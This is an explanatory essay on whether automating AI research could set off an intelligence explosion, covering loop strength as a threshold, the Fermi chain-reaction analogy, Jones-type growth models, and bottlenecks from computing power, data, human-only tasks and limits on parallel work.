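# Threshold events and arms-race dynamics in the arrival of transformative AI

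## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters disagree about when and how abruptly it will arrive. One argument for an abrupt arrival is that AI research is intellectual work, so AI systems can take part in it. Better AI then speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. The strong version of this process is called an "intelligence explosion". Companies and states that fear falling behind may also spend more on AI, and hand more of the research over to it, than they would without rivals.

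The idea dates from the 1960s, and many of the people who build AI systems now take it seriously. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. They report that many expect AI to outdo every previous technological revolution because of the feedback loop. A year after those interviews, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) warned governments that the loop could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

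### The argument in steps

With the rivalry included, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems help with the research that produces AI systems.
2. Better AI systems help more.
3. Rival developers, each anxious not to fall behind, raise their effort and delegate more of their research to AI.
4. Loop strength passes 1. Loop strength is how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces after one trip round the loop, net of rising difficulty.
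5. From then on progress accelerates by itself, even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed.
6. Transformative AI follows quickly.

AI that helps to build better AI is usually called recursive self-improvement. It is an example of positive feedback, in which a change causes further change in the same direction. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses the term even where humans still do almost all the work, or where the gains soon die out. By his definition, companies are already practising recursive self-improvement, but this alone does not imply an intelligence explosion.

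The rest of the argument partly supports the rivalry step. Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. A developer that believes this has a reason to hurry, and by hurrying it gives its rivals a reason to do the same. This is an arms race in the broad sense of a competition in which each side's effort or capability prompts the other to raise its own. Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, among others, have linked such races to the intelligence explosion.

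### The chain reaction

A pile of uranium has the same structure. A neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other material, while others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. When *k* is 0.9, one neutron leads on average to 0.9 neutrons in the next generation and 0.81 in the one after, and the reaction dies out.

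Loop strength is the same kind of number. Write it as *m*. One initial improvement then yields, counting itself,

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

The total is 10 units at a loop strength of 0.9 and 100 units at 0.99. At 1.01 the mechanism is the same, but each round adds slightly more than the one before, so the total grows without limit. The critical value is therefore 1, and a threshold crossing is the moment when loop strength passes it.

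The difference takes a while to show. After ten terms the sum stands at 9.6 for a loop strength of 0.99 and at 10.5 for 1.01, which no real measurement of research progress could tell apart. After a thousand terms the first sum has settled at 100 and the second has reached about two million. (Nobody expects an infinite total in practice. Ord doubts that anyone in the field does, and treats runaway growth as a description of the early part of a curve that something eventually flattens.)

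*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses as an example the first human-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Fermi had a neutron-absorbing rod drawn out of the pile in stages. At each stage the neutron level rose and then flattened at a new steady value. After the last pull it kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The multiplication factor, *k*, was only 1.0006. The doubling was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, coming from the breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, *k* was 0.9946, below the critical value of 1. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

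The multiplication factor determines whether the reaction sustains itself, and the delay between generations determines how fast it grows. In AI, this delay, or generation time, is how long an improvement in AI takes to produce better research on the next system. If each round of a loop just above critical took a year, everyone would have time to debate it, but they might not if each round took a day.

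Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that he intends no argument by analogy, and the differences are large. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody can make that kind of calculation for AI. Loop strength also need not stay constant. It could rise above 1 as AI takes over more of the research and fall back as the easy discoveries run out.

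In this sum, competition can increase total progress without strengthening the loop. Suppose loop strength is 0.9, and rivals respond to one another by hiring people and buying chips until they make ten initial improvements instead of one. The total rises from 10 to 100. If they instead keep their budgets fixed but delegate so much research to AI that loop strength rises to 0.99, the total also rises from 10 to 100. The two histories could look much alike from outside, but only the second brings the loop near its critical value. The fact that competition speeds up AI progress is therefore poor evidence that it pushes the loop over the threshold.

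### From Good's inference to the present

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, was the first to make the argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. An "explosive" development in science would follow, meaning one far faster than any before. His guess for the date was 1978. He worried little about rivalry, since he supposed that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would decide to join up. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

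The famous version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. In the passage that Yudkowsky and Ord both reproduce, he reasons that since designing machines is one of those activities, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

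Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on a premise he leaves out. He says that machines could design "even better" machines, but not how much better. If every machine designs a successor, and each gain is half the size of the one before, the machines keep improving forever, but the gains add up to only twice the first one. An explosion follows only if diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more research effort than the last, do not outweigh the designers' growing ability. In the terms above, Good showed that loop strength would be greater than zero and assumed that it would be at least 1.

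Later writers added the premise. The philosopher David Chalmers called his version the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Nick Bostrom's version, as *Superintelligence 6* outlines it, includes the assumption that "recalcitrance", the resistance of AI to further improvement, will not grow much once AI does most of the work of improving itself. Both assumptions are empirical claims that do not follow from the definition of ultraintelligence.

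*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from the longest early dispute over the matter, which took place on a blog in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked readers to imagine a firm called UberTool that secretly keeps improving a set of tools, using those same tools, until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He thought that bursts of mutual improvement were real but usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones,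 and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop lacked recursivity, his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He later explained that farming, science and computers all brought large gains without letting anyone enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in exactly those things. He also held that such a recursive process should either fizzle out or explode, since only an improbably exact law of diminishing returns would let it through the "soft takeoff keyhole" between the two. A reader of his post *hard takeoff* objected that he had just denied that anyone could predict such a process quantitatively, and so had no basis for calling any outcome unlikely. The objection is a good one, because calling the keyhole narrow requires knowing which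 laws of diminishing returns are likely, and the intuition about recursion does not supply that knowledge.

Hanson accepts that AI could speed up growth enormously, and by Yudkowsky's account he expected a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes him as doubting a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale and race past everyone else. Whether an explosion would be local depends largely on how much discoveries leak between developers. If each developer's discoveries soon reach its rivals, the loop runs through the whole industry, and any single firm's loop strength measures only part of it.

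By 2013 Yudkowsky had described three cases. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because returns are logarithmic. An AI that invests work *w* in itself gets back log(*w*), then log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. If *w* is 1,000 and the logarithms are natural, the sequence is 6.908, 6.915, 6.915, which barely rises after the first step. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has arguably been for the world economy during its decades of roughly exponential growth. In the "explosion", which is his own view, *k* is well above 1 and the delays are short.

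He still holds a similar view. He and Nate Soares answer "Probably" in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use the neutron example again and describe feedback loops as a common cause of threshold effects, but admit that nobody knows where the thresholds lie. They say their main conclusion, that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, does not depend on a fast takeoff, and that thresholds matter because they shorten the time left to react.

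### Four meanings of "threshold"

The literature uses "threshold" and similar words in at least four senses. Yudkowsky and Soares use "threshold" for two different things: the feedback loop, and the difference between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains differ mostly in size but whose achievements differ enormously. The comparison with chimpanzees is about how ability depends on brain size. It would hold even if no human had ever improved a brain, so it is not evidence about how strong the feedback loop is.

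A *threshold crossing*, as defined above, is loop strength passing 1.

A *capability level* is a stated standard of performance, such as matching human researchers. Good began with a capability level and inferred a crossing from it. In *New report*, the post that announced his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called Good's starting point sufficient but very far above what is necessary. On his view, the crossing could come well before AI surpasses people at everything. AI could also match human researchers without a crossing, if each advance took more research effort than the last one added and the loop therefore stayed below 1.

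A *discontinuity* is a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. A single lucky insight could cause one without any loop, and a gradual rise in loop strength from 0.99 to 1.01 need not cause one.

*Fast but continuous growth* follows one unbroken, accelerating curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world output over the last 10,000 years. On the scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden, yet it fits the same hyperbola as earlier growth. The essay accepts that progress would be very rapid once AI reached human level, but denies that this implies a jump on the way there. AI that speeds up research a little should come before AI that speeds it up a lot. Anyone who expects a jump needs a separate reason why systems just below some level should fizzle and systems just above it should not.

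Progress in AI can shock people even when it follows a smooth curve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of Yudkowsky's later dispute with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a third-tier journal. The same rate of progress later takes it from 66 to 200 in a year, which transforms society.

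### What evidence would bear on each step

It is easy to show that AI helps AI research, but hard to measure how much. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, against 1% five months earlier. This figure measures the share of the work AI did, not how much faster the research went. If that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. Better evidence would come from comparing what researchers achieve with and without AI, and repeating the comparison with each generation of models, since the second step requires the help to grow as the models improve.

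One can detect rivalry by looking at whether developers spend more, test less or delegate more after a competitor's release, and whether they ever hold back while a competitor goes ahead. Past arms races show how often such pressure led to a sudden advance and how often it only increased spending.

Researchers cannot measure loop strength directly, so they infer it by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of results. Rapid progress alone is weak evidence of a strong loop while companies keep adding staff and chips, because those additions can also speed up progress, just as adding neutrons from outside can raise the reading from a pile below critical. Estimates for a single field can also mislead. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models many fields whose advances raise one another's productivity, in an economy where higher output funds more research.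 In that model, growth becomes explosive if the combined loops overcome diminishing returns, which could happen even if no single field's loop would be strong enough alone.

Acceleration with outside inputs fixed depends on whether research labour can substitute for computing power, because copying AI researchers does not add to the chips they need for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how readily it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If research labour is a poor substitute, a million AI researchers will spend their time waiting to use the same chips.

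The final step concerns the world outside the laboratories, and Christiano has proposed a test for it. He expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports Yudkowsky's reply that regulation can keep useful but imperfect AI out of the economy, and so out of the statistics, until very late. If Yudkowsky is right, output figures would give little warning, and people would have to rely more on surveys and forecasts, which are about as reliable as the forecasters have been on earlier questions.

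## Theory: when a feedback loop becomes self-sustaining

Long before anyone applied it to AI, economists had a model of research that gets harder as it advances. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to explain how technology could keep improving at a steady rate even though new ideas get harder to find. Many recent models of the AI feedback loop start from his equation:

rate of improvement = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

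*A* is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually stands for software efficiency, meaning how much research a given stock of chips can do. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

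Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed staff, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.5, the growth rate halves each time *A* quadruples. *A* keeps growing, but more slowly than exponentially. Steady growth needs a growing staff, and in Jones's account the staff grew because better technology allowed the population to grow. If the staff grows by 1% a year, *A* ends up growing by about λ/β percent a year.

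### AI in the place of the researchers

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, as well as people would, on a fixed stock of computing power *C*. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

An improvement now affects the next one in two ways. It adds researchers, which raises the growth rate, and it uses up an idea, which lowers it. If λ/β exceeds 1, the first effect is stronger and acceleration is self-sustaining, so growth keeps speeding up without outside help. If λ/β is less than 1, growth slows down, though less than it would with a fixed human staff.

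The ratio λ/β is the model's loop strength. With a fixed staff, the level of technology at any distant date is proportional to *L*^(λ/β), so 1% more researchers eventually means λ/β percent better technology. When the researchers are AI systems, that improvement means λ/β percent more of them, whose work improves technology by a further (λ/β)² percent, and so on, giving the same sum as in the chain reaction. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the question in plain language: does doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the same number of chips, at least double the algorithms' quality?

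A similar result holds for whole economies. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that growth models of this family generally produce explosive growth once reinvested output can increase the supply of labour. Companies can use higher output to build more machines but not to create more workers. AI that substitutes for people would remove that restriction.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the number of AI researchers grows but each is only as able as the first. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would when that was more productive.

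### The same threshold in other notation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one of its inputs rises by 1%. Here, the output is the speed at which algorithms improve, and the input is how efficient they already are. Efficiency affects that speed by two routes. In the direct route, past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find. In the other, which the paper calls the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total elasticity is the sum of the routes' strengths. Growth speeds up by itself if the total is above 1, is exponential if it is exactly 1, and gradually fades if it is below 1.

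In the Jones-type model, the direct route contributes 1 − β to the total elasticity and the core loop contributes λ. The total is then 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

*R* = χ*a*/σ

The recursive gain, *a*, is how much an improvement in AI would raise later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The fraction of the benefit that survives testing, integration and deployment is χ. Frontier hardness, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder. Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by the falling cost of a fixed set of tasks. On that scale, χ*a* equals λ and σ equals β in the Jones-type model, so his reproduction number is again λ/β.

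Adding the factor χ is useful because how much of the research people have handed over to AI is a poor guide to loop strength. An AI system can work with great autonomy and still have a low χ, because most of its output fails evaluation or never reaches the next model. χ can also be high in a laboratory where people check everything, if they check quickly and well.

The total elasticity and λ/β both have a critical value of 1, but published figures for the two are not interchangeable. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 but the total elasticity is 1.3.

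### How long ten doublings take

Since the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β), each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Every case in the table begins with a 12-month doubling and runs for ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 3.5 years | 20.2 years |
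| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

The top row is below the threshold and the two bottom rows are above it. At 0.5, the explosion is obvious by the end, when the last five doublings take six months in total. At 0.1, the loop is also self-sustaining, but the second doubling is only 24 days shorter than the first. The difference is even smaller closer to the threshold. Ten doublings take 10.7 years at −0.02 and 9.4 years at 0.02, and telling the two apart early on would require noticing that each doubling took about five days longer or shorter than the last.

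Crossing the threshold changes how the process continues if nothing else intervenes. That change may take years to show, so the crossing need not look like a jump.

Other kinds of model do produce a jump. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, analyses bifurcations, in which a small change in one quantity can tip a system into a different state, and examines how random fluctuations near such a threshold generate extreme outcomes. The Jones-type model has no second state to tip into, so a sudden leap at the threshold would require a mechanism that the model does not contain.

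### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the two bottom rows, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so an infinite number of doublings would take only 14.9 years at 0.1 and 3.4 years at 0.5. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line but never reaches it. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and in an equation where *A* appears only as a power, all faster-than-exponential growth has one.

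Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. Suppose each AI researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from one another. The rate of improvement is then proportional to *A* × log *A*. Growth keeps speeding up, and *A* rises as an exponential of an exponential, but it stays finite at every date. To test whether a rule leads to a singularity, one adds up the time each small gain takes, all the way to infinity, and checks whether the total is finite. Ord admits that few rules lie between ordinary exponential growth and a singularity, and that a slight duplication effect could push a process out of that range.

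His stronger argument concerns generation time. The equations above treat feedback as instantaneous, so an AI system that gets a millionth better immediately does slightly better research. In practice, developers first have to train, test and deploy a new system. If this always takes at least some minimum time, the loop can run only a finite number of times before any given date, and each run adds a finite amount. Growth then has no vertical asymptote, however large the gains are.

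Growth reaches an asymptote only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and the gains from those generations add up to an infinite total. The second condition is easy to meet. The gains can stay constant, or even shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Ord illustrates the first condition with a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computer speeds double every two years, and at some point computers take over the work of doubling them. The next doubling takes two years, but the one after takes only one because the computers doing this work now run twice as fast. Later doublings take six months, then three, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years.

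Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the light sources that print today's chips. Improving the main training run takes months. Rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and improving it alone would soon stop producing gains. He sketches a plausible course in which growth starts as an exponential at human pace, speeds up while AI shortens the loop, becomes a much steeper exponential when the loop can get no shorter, and then levels off.

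If a developer's improvements take three months to lead to better research, the figures in the bottom row of the table stop making sense from about the sixth doubling, which would take two months. The AI would have to benefit from its discoveries before the system containing them existed.

None of this rules out self-sustaining acceleration, which requires only that growth keeps speeding up. Even if each round of the loop always takes three months, it could still multiply efficiency by more than the round before. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from an "intelligence explosion", a term they use only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Nor does any of this make the process safe, since Ord notes that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

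If an index of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the usual equation would suggest an approaching asymptote, but the same pattern also fits a curve that never has one. Ord accepts that an elasticity above 1 over some stretch of progress is evidence for an explosion. But it cannot settle the matter without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve, because slow growth at one stage can offset fast growth at another, or the reverse. He suggests that regulators might require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage of reinforcement learning.

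Some measures can also become infinite without implying unlimited capability. A machine that never fails has an infinite average time between failures, but this only means it is 100% reliable. Ord thinks roughly the same is true of the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a system completes with a stated probability. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in the test perfectly, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or at anything else the test leaves out.

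### Delay and exhaustion

Burtsev's model includes both the delay in the feedback loop and the exhaustion of ideas. It tracks how a small extra improvement affects later progress. Each round of the loop takes a time τ and multiplies the effect by the loop strength, *R*. If *R* is above 1, the effect grows, but by no more than a factor of *R* in each period τ. With a six-month delay, the effect takes at least seven years to double when *R* is 1.05, and at least six months when *R* is 2. More researchers and chips bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter development cycle or a stronger loop can raise it.

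The formula for *R* does not include the speed of research. In Burtsev's basic model, a developer that doubles its budget doubles the loop's throughput but also uses up ideas twice as fast, and the two effects cancel. Rapid progress can therefore happen well below the threshold, as long as someone keeps paying for it. Just above the threshold, an extra improvement grows very slowly, so a loop that has recently become self-amplifying may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary acceleration.

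A self-amplifying phase can also end. Burtsev assumes that a research paradigm, such as today's way of building AI models, allows only a limited amount of progress. As developers approach the limit, the difficulty of each further step grows without bound, and if the gain from AI assistance stays bounded, loop strength falls towards zero. The developers keep their gains, but those gains lead to smaller further gains each round. A new architecture or a scientific breakthrough can raise the limit and start another phase. Under this assumption, there could be several separate bursts of self-amplification, each within its own paradigm.

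He illustrates the possibilities with four scenarios that differ only in the recursive gain. In all four, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the paradigm. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), a level of broad competence, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. The feedback delay is six months, and the fraction of the benefit that survives the pipeline starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves. The peak loop strengths in the table follow from his formula.

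| Scenario | Recursive gain | Peak loop strength | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

The interval between AGI and ASI ranges from 52.8 years to less than six months across the scenarios. Feedback brings ASI forward by 22 years even in the smooth scaling scenario, which never comes near the threshold. In the weakly supercritical scenario, loop strength starts at 0.75, is above 1 only while capability climbs from about 0.11 to 0.30, and is back at 0.75 when AGI arrives. ASI still comes 71 years earlier than it would without feedback. In this model, feedback strong enough to approach the threshold has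 most of the effects that people associate with crossing it. The fastest scenario is the only one in which both AGI and ASI arrive while the loop is still amplifying itself.

These numbers are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts and the six-month delay because it seemed plausible. He says that no direct estimates exist for the recursive gain, for how sharply progress hardens or for how quickly the surviving fraction rises, and that he picked values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. The positions of AGI and ASI are just as arbitrary, and they matter a great deal. If ASI stood at 0.7 on his scale instead of 0.8, the interval without any feedback would be 32 years instead of 72. The scenarios show that one mechanism can produce very different futures, and they give no reason to think any of these futures more likely than the others. (Burtsev also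 extends the model to networks of developers, which can be self-amplifying even when no single member is.)

### Bottlenecks in computing power and data

The only limit on AI labour considered so far is that ideas run out. Most objections to an intelligence explosion concern some other input that AI labour cannot replace. Cunningham and colleagues treat every such bottleneck as a falling elasticity. Better AI still helps research, but each further 1% increase in AI capability helps less than the last because something else has become scarce. The total elasticity can then be above 1 for a while and later fall below it.

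The most discussed bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with this formula:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing power^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1. If ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the case where ρ is −0.2 and computing power stays fixed. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then speed up AI software progress only about 30-fold. With the equal weights used here, the exact figure is 2⁵, or 32. It would be 4 if ρ were −0.5 and 2 if ρ were −1.

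Strictly, this formula rules out indefinite acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. As labour becomes abundant, adding more achieves almost nothing, so the core loop fades and only rising difficulty is left. But the loop can run for a long time first. If, for illustration, λ is 0.8, β is 0.2 and ρ is −0.2, then 1% more AI labour initially raises research output by 0.5%, and loop strength starts at 2. It stays above 1 until AI labour has grown 243-fold. People living through such an episode would hardly care that it was temporary, so the size of ρ matters much more than whether it is negative. Nobody knows its size, and Cunningham and colleagues call the main attempt to estimate it, by Whitfill and Wu, inconclusive.

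Another reply is that the stock of chips can grow, because more capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make AI more capable. When Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the model, its strength adds to that of the core loop, so the two together can pass the threshold even if neither would alone. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* finds that automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. However, this acceleration is not self-sustaining without extra computing power, and its generation time includes the time needed to build factories and power stations. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for the hardware loop stronger than the evidence for the algorithmic one, but suggests that the slower loops may take five to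 20 years, while an algorithmic explosion might take a few months.

A shortage of chips can also limit what a developer can deploy without weakening the loop. In an example based on his weakly supercritical scenario, Burtsev assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. If the world has eight times the necessary capacity when AGI arrives, hardware causes no delay. If it has only twice the necessary capacity, AGI comes on schedule but ASI comes late. If it has only three quarters of the necessary capacity, both come late. The reproduction number at each level of capability is the same in all three cases.

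Data is a different kind of constraint because it may limit some abilities and not others. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord warns that performance may plateau where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones need to be in the loop. AI could become good enough at making training more efficient to push loop strength past 1 while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or a shipping company, in which case transformative AI would not follow soon after. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a reply to worries about data, which is that most algorithmic progress has consisted of getting more out of the same amount of data.

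Uneven abilities can also cause temporary accelerations that Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training only 1.8 times as efficient, and even reducing its computing needs to zero would only double the efficiency of training. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as fast. Such a spurt may pass every test for self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts, so the tests need to be repeated as the easy gains run out.

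### Tasks that still need people

The condition that λ/β exceeds 1 assumes that AI does all of the research. Benjamin Jones (2025), not the Charles Jones of the equation, looks at partial automation and identifies three factors that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

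In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) applies this kind of model to the feedback loop. He objects to treating researchers as interchangeable. If they were, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a weak AI system would equal a strong one. He finds this implausible, and many people who have managed a research team will probably agree.

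In his model, AI progress does two separate things. It raises efficiency, so that the same chips supply more labour on tasks AI can already do, and it raises capability, so that fewer tasks remain that only people can do. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires two conditions at once:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

When the technology level rises by 1%, AI labour per chip rises by η percent and the share of tasks that need people shrinks by μ percent. In this model, σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less on another. If η is 1, the first condition is λ/β above 1, as before. The second condition is new, and no amount of efficiency can make up for failing to meet it.

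Suppose σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses in his calculations. If half the tasks still need people, even unlimited AI labour can raise research output to only about six times what the human staff could produce alone. If a tenth of the tasks need people, the maximum is about 370 times. Each cut in the human share raises the maximum, but a developer reaches it only with enough AI labour. Improving capability without efficiency therefore also fails, because it spreads the same chips ever more thinly over more tasks.

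An explosion therefore doesn't require AI research ever to become fully automated, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. If λ equals β, for example, each doubling of the technology level must cut the human share by about a quarter. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* similarly concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This answers the objection that some part of research will always need a person, but only if the human share never stops shrinking. If automation stopped at 90% of tasks, perhaps because only people could judge which questions were worth asking, research output would approach a fixed ceiling and loop strength would eventually fall below 1. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training runs need, so it does not answer the objection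 about chips.

### Limits on working in parallel

In Charles Jones's equation, a developer can speed up progress without limit just by adding researchers. Duplicated work reduces the benefit of each doubling of staff, but by the same proportion whether the staff grows from ten to twenty or from ten billion to twenty billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding researchers cannot speed up progress without limit. A robot factory will not double its productivity in the next ten minutes, however many engineers it hires. The engineers have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over, and some of these steps cannot start until others have finished. A long training run has the same problem, because many of its calculations need the results of earlier ones.

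He therefore adds parallelization technology, his term for the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Software for managing teams of AI agents is an example. Research can use only as many researchers as this technology allows, and improving it is itself a research problem.

The outcome depends on how fast the feedback loop improves. If it keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the earlier results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without causing growth to accelerate indefinitely.

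AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies start with the same knowledge, need no years of training and can read one another's code and experiment logs directly. Trammell accepts this and expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly increase the number who can usefully work at once. But he argues that there would still be a limit, which a fast-growing population of researchers would eventually reach. Today, copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, a weakness that human teams share to a much smaller degree. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this weakness in time, because they can alter AI systems far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

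Trammell's argument weakens a common way of estimating loop strength, which is to compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. In his model too, software progress on fixed inputs will not explode if algorithms have improved more slowly than inputs have grown. If they have improved faster, an explosion follows only if parallelization technology can keep up, which researchers have barely studied. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that size.

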